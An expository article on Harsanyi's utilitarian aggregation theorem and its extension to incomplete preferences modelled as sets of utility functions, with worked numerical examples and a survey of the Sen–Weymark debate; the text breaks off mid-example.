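# Utilitarian aggregation when individual preferences are incomplete or indeterminate

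## Harsanyi's theorem when every preference is complete

Utilitarian aggregation means ranking options for a group by adding up how good each option is for each member. The philosopher Hilary Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Jeremy Bentham and the other classical utilitarians offered very little argument for why the overall good should be a sum of people's well-being rather than some other function of it. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for a sum in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Suppose every individual ranks risky options by expected utility, society does too, and society follows its members' preferences whenever they all agree. Then society's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions.

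Most of the famous results in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking, are impossibility theorems. Harsanyi's is a positive result, and *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) notes that many readers take it as a strong argument for utilitarianism. The theorem assumes that everyone can compare any two options, however unlike, and that the planner who combines their preferences knows every comparison. In practice, people hesitate between options, and planners, such as ministries weighing policies or companies training AI systems on the judgements of thousands of strangers, have incomplete data. Later researchers change one part of the theorem at a time to find out how much of the utilitarian sum remains when preferences have gaps.

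### Lotteries and expected utility

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a quarter chance that the town builds a park and a three-quarter chance that it builds nothing. Everyone accepts the probabilities, as they would for a fair die. Danan and colleagues recount a series of papers in which the positive result turns into an impossibility once people disagree about the probabilities.

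John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave their names to the vNM axioms, a set of conditions on one person's preferences among lotteries:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person finds the first at least as good as the second, or the second at least as good as the first, or both (in which case she is indifferent).
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
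- Independence: mixing p and q with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which of them she prefers.
- Continuity: if a sequence of lotteries approaches p, and she finds each of them at least as good as q, then she finds p at least as good as q. The same goes for "at most as good".

A person who satisfies all four behaves as if she had assigned a number to each outcome and ranked lotteries by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. The numbers are her vNM utility function, and the average is her expected utility. Her preferences determine the numbers except for the choice of zero and unit, which is arbitrary, as with a temperature scale.

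Suppose Ann prefers a park to a library, and prefers either to nothing. She is indifferent between a library for certain and a one-in-four chance of a park, with nothing otherwise. If nothing has utility 0 and the park has utility 4, the library must have utility 1, because ¼ × 4 = 1. A lottery with a 50 per cent chance of the library, a 10 per cent chance of the park and a 40 per cent chance of nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so she would rather have the library for certain.

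### The theorem and a worked case

Let u₁, …, uₙ be the vNM utility functions of n people, and let society's ranking of lotteries also satisfy the four axioms, with utility function u₀. Two conditions can link society's ranking to individual preferences. Pareto indifference says that if every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. Pareto preference says that if every individual finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does society. Danan and colleagues state the theorem in two parts.

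1. Pareto indifference holds if and only if u₀ = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b for some weights a₁, …, aₙ, which may be positive, negative or zero, and some constant b.
2. Pareto preference holds if and only if the same equation holds for some weights that are all zero or positive.

The constant b shifts every outcome's social utility equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The weights in the first part can be negative. For example, if a society has one member and its preferences are always the opposite of hers, it satisfies Pareto indifference with a weight of −1. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Harsanyi used the indifference condition in 1955 and suggested a stronger one in a footnote. If society must also strictly prefer one lottery to another whenever someone does and nobody has the opposite preference, then its preferences can be represented with positive weights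 for everyone.

Now give Ann a neighbour, Bob, and a council that decides for both of them.

| | Ann | Bob | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Library | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can find Bob's weight by comparing two lotteries that Ann values equally, because only Bob's utility can then affect the council's preference between them. Ann is indifferent between a certain library and a quarter chance of the park. The certain library gives Bob 3 − 0.25 = 2.75 more utility and the council 7 − 1.5 = 5.5 more, so Bob's weight is 5.5 / 2.75 = 2. Similarly, Bob is indifferent between a certain park and a one-third chance of the library. Ann and the council each gain 3⅔ from the certain park, so Ann's weight is 1. These weights reproduce the council's utilities, which are 4 + 2 × 1 = 6 for the park and 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 for the library.

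A different council assigns 15 to the park, 1 to the library and 0 to building nothing. Among these certain outcomes, Ann and Bob agree only that building either one is better than building nothing, and the council's ranking satisfies unanimity because it agrees with them. But its numbers are four times Ann's minus Bob's, and the negative weight on Bob makes it violate unanimity over lotteries. The council prefers a quarter chance of the park (3.75) to a certain library (1), although Ann is indifferent and Bob would much rather have the library. Unanimity over lotteries is a far more demanding condition than unanimity over certain outcomes, and it gives the theorem most of its strength.

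### Why it goes through

Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so shifting some probability from one outcome to another changes everyone's expected utility in proportion to the shift. Suppose we add a fourth outcome to the table, the park and the library together, worth 5 to Ann and 4 to Bob. An even chance of park or library gives Ann 2.5 and Bob 2, and so does an even chance of both buildings or nothing. Ann and Bob are each indifferent between the two lotteries, so by Pareto indifference the first council must be indifferent as well. It values the first lottery at 6.5, so it has to value the two buildings together at 13, which is 5 + 2 × 4, the old weights applied to the new outcome.

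Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, build a general proof on this step. They remove, one by one, outcomes whose utilities are combinations of the others' (as those of the two buildings together are here), until none are left. Whatever utilities society assigns to the remaining outcomes, some choice of weights on people's utilities will reproduce them. With Ann, Bob and three outcomes, there is nothing to remove, and Pareto indifference by itself rules out nothing. For each removed outcome, there is a pair of lotteries between which everybody is indifferent. Society must then be indifferent too, so the same weights also give its utility for that outcome. Peitler and Schlag also report that Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, which helps to explain why the literature has so many proofs of the theorem.

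The argument for non-negative weights is geometric. A change from one lottery to another can be treated as a direction in which probability moves. The directions that a person does not mind fill the half of the space on one side of a plane determined by her utility function. Under Pareto preference, any direction that lies in everyone's half must also lie in society's half. It follows, by a standard fact about linear inequalities, that u₀ is, apart from the constant, a sum of the individual utilities with non-negative weights. The set of all such sums is a cone. If u₀ lay outside it, a plane would separate u₀ from the cone, and that plane would correspond to a change that no individual minds and society opposes. For the second council, this is the change from a quarter chance of the park to a certain library.

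Harsanyi's conclusion still holds approximately if society's departures from unanimity are small. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, lets society rank y above x even when everyone finds x at least as good, provided that society's utility for y never exceeds its utility for x by more than some small number ε. Society's utility function then stays within ε/2 of a weighted sum of individual utilities with non-negative weights. The size of ε is meaningful only relative to the scale of society's utility, and rescaling the individuals' utilities makes no difference.

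The argument relies on completeness when it uses the word "half". Danan and colleagues point out that, given the other axioms (with continuity slightly strengthened), a preference is complete exactly when a single utility function represents it. Each person then contributes one ray to the cone, and the weights determine how far to go along each ray. Suppose instead that Ann prefers the library to a 10 per cent chance of the park, and a 50 per cent chance of the park to the library, but cannot rank the library against any chance in between. A set of utility functions now represents her preference, and her number for the library could be anything from 0.4 to 2. The first council's ranking is as definite as before, but the weight on Bob that reproduces it now runs from 1.6 to about 2.2, depending on which number we pick for Ann. Completeness of society's preference likewise guarantees that there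 is a single function u₀ to locate.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not establish that everyone has equal weight. If all of Ann's numbers are multiplied by ten, as the axioms allow, her weight drops from 1 to 0.1 and the council's ranking stays the same. Rescaling can turn every positive weight into 1, so the existence of an unweighted sum that represents the council's ranking is no evidence that the council treats people equally. Greaves accepts this criticism and takes Harsanyi's conclusion to be weighted utilitarianism, a label Weymark also uses in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). Equal treatment requires some way to compare Ann's unit with Bob's, and *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) attributes the differences between several rival utilitarian sums solely to the choice of unit.

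The weights are unique exactly when the individual utilities are affinely independent, which means that no one's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant (Fleurbaey and Mongin 2015, *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*). Suppose a third resident, Carla, has utilities equal to Ann's plus Bob's. The first council's ranking then fits weights on Ann, Bob and Carla of 1, 2 and 0, but also 0, 1 and 1, or 2, 3 and −1. So under Pareto preference some set of non-negative weights exists, but the ranking does not in general determine how much a person counts, or even whether her weight is positive or negative. This is normal in large groups, because with k outcomes at most k − 1 people can have affinely independent utilities. A town of a thousand choosing among ten projects, for example, cannot have unique weights.

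The deepest dispute is over whether Harsanyi's sum adds up anything a utilitarian should care about. The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s and 1980s that vNM numbers describe choices under risk, and that nobody has shown them to measure welfare. Ann's well-being might be the square root of her vNM utility, which would make it 2 for the park, 1 for the library and 0 for nothing. That scale ranks the three outcomes in the same order. But a council that added vNM utilities would then be adding the square of Ann's well-being, whereas classical utilitarians add well-being itself. Sen concluded that Harsanyi had proved a representation theorem with little ethical content. John Weymark added that even the linear form is a matter of convention. The vNM axioms concern only the ordering of lotteries, and any increasing transformation of expected utility represents that ordering equally well,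 though society's function is then no longer linear in the individual numbers. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) says both criticisms rest on the same point, that vNM theory is ordinal but Harsanyi's conclusions need utility to be cardinal.

Fleurbaey and Mongin reply by modelling the classical utilitarian as an observer who already ranks certain outcomes by the plain sum of people's welfare. The welfare scales need only agree with each person's own ordering of those outcomes. Their key assumption is that this observer can extend the ranking to lotteries while obeying the vNM axioms and Pareto indifference. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that a weighted sum of vNM utilities also represents the observer's ranking. If outcomes vary continuously and people's welfare levels can move independently of one another, the two sums can give the same ranking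 only if each welfare scale is a vNM utility function, apart from the choice of zero and unit. It follows that anyone who accepts Harsanyi's conditions, utilitarian or not, maximises a weighted sum of welfare, though Fleurbaey and Mongin concede that the weights may be unequal. This seems a good reply to Sen's complaint as he stated it, but someone who holds on to the square-root scale can deny the key assumption and say that a utilitarian facing risk should sometimes overrule what everybody prefers.

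Greaves defends Harsanyi differently. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not settle which of several numerical scales they referred to. There was a fact about whether Ann was better off with the park, but perhaps none about whether the park was four times or twice the improvement that the library was. If so, Harsanyi proposed one way to make a vague term precise and then proved something about it, rather than confusing welfare with something else, and his disagreement with Sen is about what a word means. Greaves is tentative about the word's history, and her argument does not help determine the weights.

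Both defences leave Harsanyi's conditions themselves open to attack. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to imposing the vNM axioms on society. If two people have equal claims to a single indivisible good, society may be indifferent about who gets it and still prefer to toss a coin, but these preferences together violate independence. Completeness has received less attention in this debate, although it is as strong a requirement as independence, for Ann as much as for the council.

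## Incomplete and indeterminate preferences as sets of utility functions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about completeness. They conceded that a person may not always know which of two alternatives she prefers, and thought a theory without the assumption was possible, with utility as a many-dimensional vector instead of a number, but they never worked it out. The game theorist Robert Aumann made the first systematic attempt in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He held that all the vNM axioms describe real behaviour inaccurately, and that completeness alone is "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Later work represents a person by a set of vNM utility functions. She prefers one lottery to another when the functions agree on it, and has no preference either way when they conflict.

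### Incomparable and indifferent

Two options are incomparable for a person if she finds neither at least as good as the other, and she is indifferent between them if she finds each at least as good as the other. We can't tell incomparability from indifference by a single choice, because she may pick at random in either case.

A small improvement to one option can distinguish indifference from an incomplete preference. Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, takes an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Four quarters are worth exactly as much as a dollar bill, so adding a penny to either side makes that side worth more. Now suppose someone finds the taste of a cup of tea neither better nor worse than that of a cup of coffee. A little sugar improves the tea, but she still doesn't find it better than the coffee. If she had found plain tea exactly as good as coffee,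 then by transitivity she would find the sweetened tea better than coffee, so she can't have been indifferent.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at this argument in 1954, and Duncan Luce presented a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Philosophers later applied it to value as well as preference. In Joseph Raz's example, a career as a clarinettist is neither better nor worse than one as a lawyer, and a slightly improved legal career is still not better than the clarinettist's.

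Hesitation of this kind is common in practice, and recording it as a tie is a mistake because ties are transitive and incomparability is not. For example, someone may find coffee incomparable with both sweetened and plain tea, yet prefer sweetened tea to plain. If a survey counts "I can't decide" as "equally good", its results will imply that the two teas are equally good, which contradicts that preference.

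The test does not show why the person hesitates. She may have a ranking that she can't access, or it may be indeterminate what her ranking is. Chang thinks that tea and coffee stand in a further positive relation, which she calls being "on a par". Some philosophers use "incomparable" only for options with no positive relation at all. The distinction between parity and incomparability matters less for aggregation than in the philosophy of value, because Schoenfield models parity with the same sets of utility functions that economists use for incomplete preferences.

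### Ann and Ben

We can check each claim with simple arithmetic in a new example. A town has one vacant site and four possible uses for it: a theatre (x), a swimming pool (y), a small library (q) and a rubbish dump (d). Ann has a single utility function. Ben's utility set contains the functions v and w and every mixture of the two.

| | Ann | Ben's v | Ben's w | Ben's utility interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
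| x (theatre) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 to 3 |
| y (pool) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 to 3 |
| q (library) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| d (dump) | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The mixture tv + (1 − t)w assigns utility 3t to the theatre, 3 − 3t to the pool, 1 to the library and −5 to the dump. Ben finds one lottery at least as good as another when all of these functions give it at least as high an expected utility. We only have to check v and w, because the difference in expected utility between two lotteries under a mixture always lies between the differences under v and w.

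Ben cannot compare the theatre, the library and the pool with one another, because v ranks them in that order, from best to worst, and w ranks them in the opposite order. The theatre has a utility of 3 on v and 0 on w, while the library has 1 on both. But all the functions, including Ann's, rank the dump last.

Suppose slightly better seats add 0.1 to the theatre in every one of Ben's functions. He prefers the improved theatre to the original. But it is worth only 0.1 on w, still below the library's 1 and the pool's 3, and on v it is still above both. He still ranks it neither above nor below either of them, so he was not indifferent between the original theatre and the library or the pool. Adding 0.1 to the pool instead shows the same for the pool and the library, since the pool is then worth 0.1 on v and 3.1 on w, against 1 for the library on both. The theatre would have to improve by 1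 before he found it at least as good as the library, and by 3 for the pool.

Ben also has some definite preferences involving lotteries. He prefers the library to a gamble on the theatre with a 30 per cent risk of the dump, since the gamble is worth 0.6 on v and −1.5 on w. If the risk falls to 20 per cent, the gamble is worth 1.4 on v, and he can no longer compare the two. He also prefers a coin flip between x and y to q, although he ranks neither x nor y above q. Lederman (2023) turns this pattern into a puzzle about rational choice in *Of marbles and matchsticks*.

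### Why a planner might end up with a set

Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2012), in *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities*, call a person's utility indeterminate whenever the planner can assign her only a set of possible utility functions. They intend the term to cover several different situations, and Ben's numbers are consistent with all of them.

Ben may be unable to rank the theatre and the pool. He knows what each would bring to the town, but his values don't settle how much of one is worth how much of the other. His set then describes his preference in full, and asking him more questions would not shrink it. A planner who uses v for him is adding a judgement he does not hold, rather than guessing at his view.

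Ben may instead be unsure of his own tastes. He hasn't swum since he left school and doesn't know whether he would use a pool. Each function is then a hypothesis about what he will turn out to like, and he might attach probabilities to these hypotheses. If he thinks v and w equally likely, and measures both on one scale, their average gives 1.5 to the theatre, 1.5 to the pool and 1 to the library. This average represents a complete preference, so a set of functions is needed for uncertainty about tastes only if he lacks the probabilities or the common scale.

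Some economic models give a person several "selves". One of Ben's selves wants evenings out and has the utility function v, another wants to get fit and has w, and Ben's preference consists of the rankings they agree on. Ben is then a small society under a unanimity rule. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, point out that real groups have the same structure, since Pareto dominance, the most common social ordering in economics, is an incomplete preference. On this reading, no self has a mixture of v and w as its utility function. Including the mixtures does not change Ben's preference, because they agree on whatever v and w agree on.

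The philosopher John Broome would deny that the theatre and the pool are incomparable. He thinks "better than" is vague, like "bald". If Ben's preferences are vague in the same way, each function in the set is one acceptable way of making them precise. Under each function, Ben prefers the theatre, prefers the pool or is indifferent, so it is true that one of these holds, but there is no fact about which. If he instead cannot rank the two, all three claims are false.

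Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. Suppose we improve the theatre little by little until it is better than the pool. If there were a zone of incomparability along the way, its edge would surely be vague. Near the edge it would be false that the pool is better, but not false that the theatre is better. Broome's "collapsing principle" implies that the theatre is then better, which would make the edge sharp. He concludes that there is no such zone. Critics have offered many counterexamples to the principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution about a conclusion that depends on it. A more modest argument for the vagueness view is that everyone already accepts that words are vague, so if vagueness can explain why the small improvement doesn't settle which option is better, we don't need a further relation between options.

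Finally, Ben may have a definite ranking of everything, while the planner has seen only some of his answers. The economist Charles Manski has studied this situation under the name of partial identification. The set then describes the planner's knowledge of Ben's preferences. If she learns that he prefers the theatre to the library, she can discard every mixture with less than a third of v, although the pool stays incomparable with both. A planner who knows only that people prefer more money to less must start with every increasing utility function. One lottery over money is at least as good as another under all these functions only if, for every sum, it gives at least as high a chance of exceeding that sum. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance, and Dubra and colleagues treat it as a standard example of an incomplete preference.

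Formally, these cases are the same, so a theorem about utility sets applies to all of them. But whether its axioms are reasonable may well depend on the case. If Ben has a definite ranking that the planner doesn't know, she can misrepresent it by choosing v. If he has no definite ranking, she can't make that mistake, though he may still object to her choosing for him.

### The expected multi-utility theorem

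Aumann's own approach did not use a set. He looked for a single function that respects a person's preferences as far as they go: if she strictly prefers p to q, the function gives p the higher expected utility, and if she is indifferent, it gives them the same. For Ben, the sum of v and w does this, with 3 for the theatre, 3 for the pool, 2 for the library and −10 for the dump. The function v would not do by itself. It gives the pool the same value, 0, as a lottery with a five-sixths chance of the library and a one-sixth chance of the dump. Ben strictly prefers the pool, because w gives it 3 and the lottery 0. (Schoenfield's model is stricter. It calls one option better only if every function puts it strictly higher, so it would count these two as on a par.)

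Such a function is useful for finding an option that nothing else beats, but it doesn't show where the person is undecided. The sum of v and w ranks the theatre above the library, even though Ben is undecided between them. This is Dubra and colleagues' main objection to the approach. The approach also had technical problems. Aumann (1964), in a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, withdrew one of the theorems as first stated. It does hold if a finite number of linear functions define the preference, or if the continuity axiom is stronger.

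A utility set keeps the information that Aumann's function loses. Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells gave conditions for one in a 1998 working paper, later published as Baucells and Shapley's *Multiperson utility* (2008), and Dubra and colleagues proved the version that economists now usually cite. For a finite number of outcomes, it keeps the vNM axioms with these changes:

- Reflexivity replaces completeness. Every lottery is at least as good as itself, but two different lotteries may be incomparable.
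- Transitivity and independence stay as they were.
- Continuity now allows both lotteries to move. If one sequence of lotteries approaches p, another approaches q, and each member of the first is at least as good as the corresponding member of the second, then p is at least as good as q.

The expected multi-utility theorem says that a preference satisfies these axioms if and only if there is a convex set U of utility functions such that

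p is at least as good as q ⇔ Σ p(z)u(z) ≥ Σ q(z)u(z) for every u in U,

where the sums run over all outcomes z. The person is indifferent when every function gives the two lotteries the same expected utility, and cannot compare them when some functions strictly favour p and others strictly favour q. Her preference is complete if U contains a single function, or several that differ only in their zero and unit.

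The proof begins by showing that only the change from one lottery to another matters. Suppose Ben finds an even mixture of p and r at least as good as an even mixture of q and r. To cancel r, we mix both lotteries with p, and separately mix both with q, giving the added lottery a weight of one third each time. Independence and transitivity then imply that he finds ⅔p + ⅓r at least as good as ⅔q + ⅓r. Similar steps raise the shares of p and q from ⅔ to ⅘, then to 8/9 and so on towards 1, so by continuity Ben finds p itself at least as good as q. It follows that if he accepts a shift of probability in one lottery, he accepts the same shift, scaled up or down, in any other lottery where the probabilities allow it.

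The shifts that he accepts form a cone. For somebody with a complete preference, the cone is the half-space from the proof of Harsanyi's theorem (or the whole space, if she is indifferent between everything). Ben's cone is narrower. If the four probabilities change by Δx, Δy, Δq and Δd, he accepts the change only if both of these hold:

3Δx + Δq − 5Δd ≥ 0 and 3Δy + Δq − 5Δd ≥ 0.

Replacing the library with the theatre gives 2 in the left-hand expression and −1 in the right-hand one. The reverse swap gives −2 and 1. Neither swap lies in the cone, whereas a half-space contains at least one of any change and its reverse. Continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary, so for any change outside the cone, some plane through the origin has that change on one side and the whole cone on the other. Each such plane corresponds to a utility function for which the change lowers utility but no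 change the person accepts does. When the theatre replaces the library, w is one such function. The set of all utility functions for which no change in the cone lowers utility represents the preference exactly.

Continuity raises further problems when there are infinitely many outcomes, though not in cases like a town choosing among four uses for a site. Baucells and Shapley needed the cone to have an interior. This condition is automatic in finite dimensions, but Dubra and colleagues found it hard to justify as an axiom about preferences, so they strengthened continuity instead. They knew that a weaker form of their continuity axiom, in which one of the lotteries stays fixed, is enough with finitely many outcomes, but they could not say whether it is enough with infinitely many. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*,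 give a partial answer by showing that a still weaker axiom, which applies only along straight lines between lotteries, is not enough. With infinitely many possible prizes, such as every sum of money up to a million pounds, some preferences satisfy this axiom and independence but cannot be represented by a set of utility functions. Whether the fixed-lottery form is enough in that setting remains open.

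### How much the preference determines

Sets of utility functions that represent the same incomplete preference can differ by much more than the choice of one zero and one unit. Adding all constant functions to such a set, then taking all non-negative multiples, sums, and limits, generates a closed cone of functions. By the uniqueness theorem of Dubra and colleagues, two sets represent the same preference exactly when they generate the same cone. McCarthy and colleagues prove an abstract version of this result.

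Ben's cone of functions contains everything of the form αv + βw + γ, where α and β are zero or positive and γ is any constant. We can therefore double v and leave w alone without changing the preference represented, since doubling v never changes which of two lotteries has the higher expected utility under v. In the mixtures of (6, 0, 2, −10) and (0, 3, 1, −5), however, the theatre ranges from 0 to 6 while the pool still ranges from 0 to 3, and the library, which had the value 1 in every original mixture, ranges from 1 to 2. We can choose the zero and unit of each starting function separately. The theatre and the pool had the same interval in the table because of the numbers chosen, not because of anything in Ben's preference.

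### A preference or a range of levels

Besides representing a person's preferences, a utility set can record how high her utility might be, and her preferences may give no information about this. Danan and colleagues give an example in which the set contains all mixtures of two constant functions, one that assigns 0 to every lottery and one that assigns 1. Every function in the set is constant, so a person with this set is indifferent between all lotteries, but her utility interval for each lottery runs from 0 to 1.

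Another person's set might contain every function with values between 0 and 1. Any two different lotteries are then incomparable for him, because some functions in his set assign a higher expected utility to one and some to the other. His utility interval for each outcome, like hers, runs from 0 to 1. A planner who keeps only the intervals therefore cannot distinguish total indifference from total incomparability.

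The missing information is how the values of different options vary together. For the indifferent person, the theatre and the pool may both be worth 0.2 or both be worth 0.9, but their values are always equal. With the original v and w, Ben's values for them always add up to 3. An even chance of theatre or pool is therefore worth exactly 1.5 in all of his functions, whereas averaging his two intervals gives the range from 0 to 3.

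Intervals are informative if the planner has some independent evidence about levels of well-being, in units that are comparable between people. The set of constants then makes sense as a description of someone who the planner knows is indifferent to what the town builds, but whose level of well-being is unknown. The planner cannot get this evidence from preferences, since Ben's are the same whether the theatre's interval ends at 3 or at 6. Suppose she simply adds Ann's utility to each of Ben's functions. The social interval for the theatre runs from 1 to 4 if she uses the original v, and from 1 to 7 if she doubles it. The social preference can change as well. With the original set, society cannot compare the theatre with the pool, because the totals are 4 for the theatre and 0 for the pool on v, but 1 and 3 on w. If she instead leaves v alone and divides w by six, the totals on w become 1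 for the theatre and 0.5 for the pool, and society prefers the theatre, although Ann's and Ben's preferences are unchanged.

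## What the Pareto principle implies for incomplete preferences

Harsanyi's sum survives when people cannot rank everything, but society may end up with a whole set of sums. In 2015 Danan and colleagues took a single fixed profile, in which every individual has a utility set and society has one too, and worked out what unanimity requires of society's set. Under Pareto preference, each utility function in society's set is a weighted sum of individual functions, one from each person's set, with weights that are zero or positive:

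u₀ = θ₁u₁ + … + θₙuₙ + γ, with every θᵢ ≥ 0 and every uᵢ in Uᵢ.

As before, the constant γ has no effect on the ranking. Two functions in society's set may use different weights and different utility functions for the same person, and sometimes the weights have to vary with the functions. Society need not use every possible combination. The converse holds because if everyone finds p at least as good as q, then every function in every set gives p at least as high an expected utility as q, and so does any sum of this form. When each set contains a single function, the theorem reduces to Harsanyi's. The theorem also requires a technical condition, closedness, which fails only in unusual cases.

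### A council for Ann and Ben

Ann values the theatre at 1, the pool at 0, the library at 2 and the dump at −5. Ben's set of utility functions consists of v, w and their mixtures. Suppose a council gives Ann and Ben a weight of 1 each and keeps all of Ben's functions. The council's set then contains Ann's function plus v, Ann's function plus w, and all mixtures of these two sums.

| | Ann + v | Ann + w |
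|---|---|---|
| x (theatre) | 4 | 1 |
| y (pool) | 0 | 3 |
| q (library) | 3 | 3 |
| d (dump) | −10 | −10 |

The council cannot compare the theatre with the pool or the library, because the two columns rank both pairs differently. But it prefers the library to the pool, even though Ben cannot compare them. The library scores 3 more than the pool in the first column and the same in the second. Ann gains 2 from having the library instead of the pool, and Ben loses at most 2 under any of his functions, so the library's total is never lower than the pool's.

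If we raise Ann's weight and leave Ben's at 1, the council can compare more options. It prefers the library to the pool once her weight reaches 1, the library to the theatre once it reaches 2, and the theatre to the pool once it reaches 3. From then on the council ranks the three buildings exactly as Ann does, although Ben can't rank any two of them. Some indecision about lotteries always remains. When Ann's weight is 3, for example, the council still can't compare a certain theatre with a 60 per cent chance of the pool and a 40 per cent chance of the library. A person's indecision therefore leaves society undecided only where other people's stakes are too small to outweigh the spread of values in that person's set. All these thresholds depend on the arbitrary units of v and w.

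### Why unanimity leads to sums

The proof uses the cone of changes that each person accepts. Ben's cone is defined by the two inequalities given earlier, and Ann's by the single inequality Δx + 2Δq − 5Δd ≥ 0. The changes that both accept satisfy all three inequalities and form the intersection of the two cones. Pareto preference requires society's cone to contain this intersection.

Danan and colleagues then move from changes to utility functions. The functions whose expected value no change in a cone lowers form its dual cone. If one cone contains another, its dual is the smaller of the two, since a society that must accept more changes has fewer functions to choose from. Society's functions must therefore lie in the dual of the intersection. By a standard result in convex analysis, the dual of an intersection is the sum of the individual duals, together with any limit points that the sum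 lacks. Ann's dual cone contains the non-negative multiples of her function u, plus constants, and Ben's is his familiar cone of functions bv + cw plus a constant. Every function that the council may use is therefore

au + bv + cw + a constant, with a, b and c zero or positive.

Ben's two terms can now be combined into one. If b and c are not both zero, then bv + cw = (b + c)u, where u is the mixture of v and w that gives v the share b/(b + c). Ben's set is convex, so it contains u, and his weight is b + c.

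To illustrate the theorem, suppose a council assigns 3 to the theatre, 3 to the pool, 0 to the library and −5 to the dump. Ann and Ben agree only that the dump is the worst of the four. The council also ranks it last, so it respects unanimity when outcomes are certain. But the only combination of u, v and w that reproduces the council's numbers gives Ann a weight of about −1.24. By the theorem, there must be a change that both residents accept and the council opposes. One such change replaces a lottery with the library for sure, where the lottery gives a 40 per cent chance of the theatre, a 40 per cent chance of the pool and a 20 per cent chance of the dump. Ann's utility rises from −0.6 to 2, and Ben's rises from 0.2 to 1 on both v and w, while the council's falls from 1.4 to 0.

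For sets like Ben's, which consist of the mixtures of finitely many functions, Danan and colleagues mention a shorter proof that replaces Ben with two imaginary residents who have complete preferences, one with the function v and the other with w. These two and Ann are unanimous exactly when Ann and Ben are, so the result follows from Harsanyi's original theorem. Pareto preference therefore has the same implications for a town with one undecided Ben as for a town with two decided residents who disagree. The theorem involves no count of persons, so the requirement that each person count once needs a separate assumption. To cover infinitely many individuals, Danan and colleagues pool everybody's functions into the utility set of one artificial person and apply the theorem to a society of one. Each social function is still a sum of finitely many terms.

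### Pareto indifference gives much less

Under Pareto indifference, Harsanyi's weights could be negative, but each person still had one weight. With incomplete preferences, even this fails. Danan and colleagues prove that Pareto indifference holds if and only if every function in society's set has the form

u₀ = (α₁u₁ − β₁v₁) + … + (αₙuₙ − βₙvₙ) + γ,

where all the α and β are zero or positive, and uᵢ and vᵢ both come from person i's set. They call this bi-utilitarian, because it uses two functions per person, one with a non-negative weight and one with a non-positive weight. If a person's preference is complete, the two functions coincide and the two weights combine into one.

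Their example has four outcomes and two people. The first person has a single function u₁, and the second has a set that consists of f, g and their mixtures.

| | Society | u₁ | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Society's function equals u₁ + 2f − g, and one signed weight per person isn't enough to produce it. Every function in the second person's set assigns 0 to B, 1 to C, 0 to D, and some number between −1 and 1 to A. Since society and both individuals assign 0 to D, the constant must be 0. Only the first person's function contributes to B and only the second person's contributes to C, so both weights must be 1. Their sum for A is then at most 2, but society assigns 4. The bi-utilitarian formula reaches 4 by extrapolating along the line through f and g to 2f − g, which assigns 3 to A and 1 to C and lies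 well outside the second person's set.

As with complete preferences, society's preferences can conflict with those of its members. In the example, the first person is indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C. The second person prefers the chance of B or C, since f assigns 0.5 to both lotteries, while g assigns −0.5 to the chance of A or D and 0.5 to the chance of B or C. Society prefers the chance of A or D, which it values at 2, to the chance of B or C, which it values at 1.

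The proof treats each person as if she accepted only the changes to which she is indifferent. These changes form a subspace, and its dual contains all combinations of her functions, with coefficients of either sign. Incompleteness makes this subspace smaller, because a person is indifferent between two lotteries only if each of her functions gives them exactly the same value. In the example, as in the case of Ann and Ben, the two people are never both indifferent between two different lotteries, so society satisfies Pareto indifference whatever it prefers. If Ann and Ben both had complete preferences, then with four outcomes they would always both be indifferent between some pair of different lotteries, and Pareto indifference would place some constraint on society's preferences. Pareto indifference was enough for much of Harsanyi's argument, but when people's preferences are incomplete,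 the argument depends almost entirely on Pareto preference.

### When the weights run off to infinity

Closedness means that the sum of everyone's cones of utility functions, together with the constants, contains all its limit points. This sum may not be closed even if each person's cone is. If it isn't closed, we can conclude only that society's functions are limits of weighted sums, and some may not be weighted sums themselves.

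Danan and colleagues construct a case with four outcomes and two people. The first person's utilities are −1, 1, 0 and 0. The second person's set contains every function of the form

1, s, t, −1 − s − t, where s² + t² ≤ 1.

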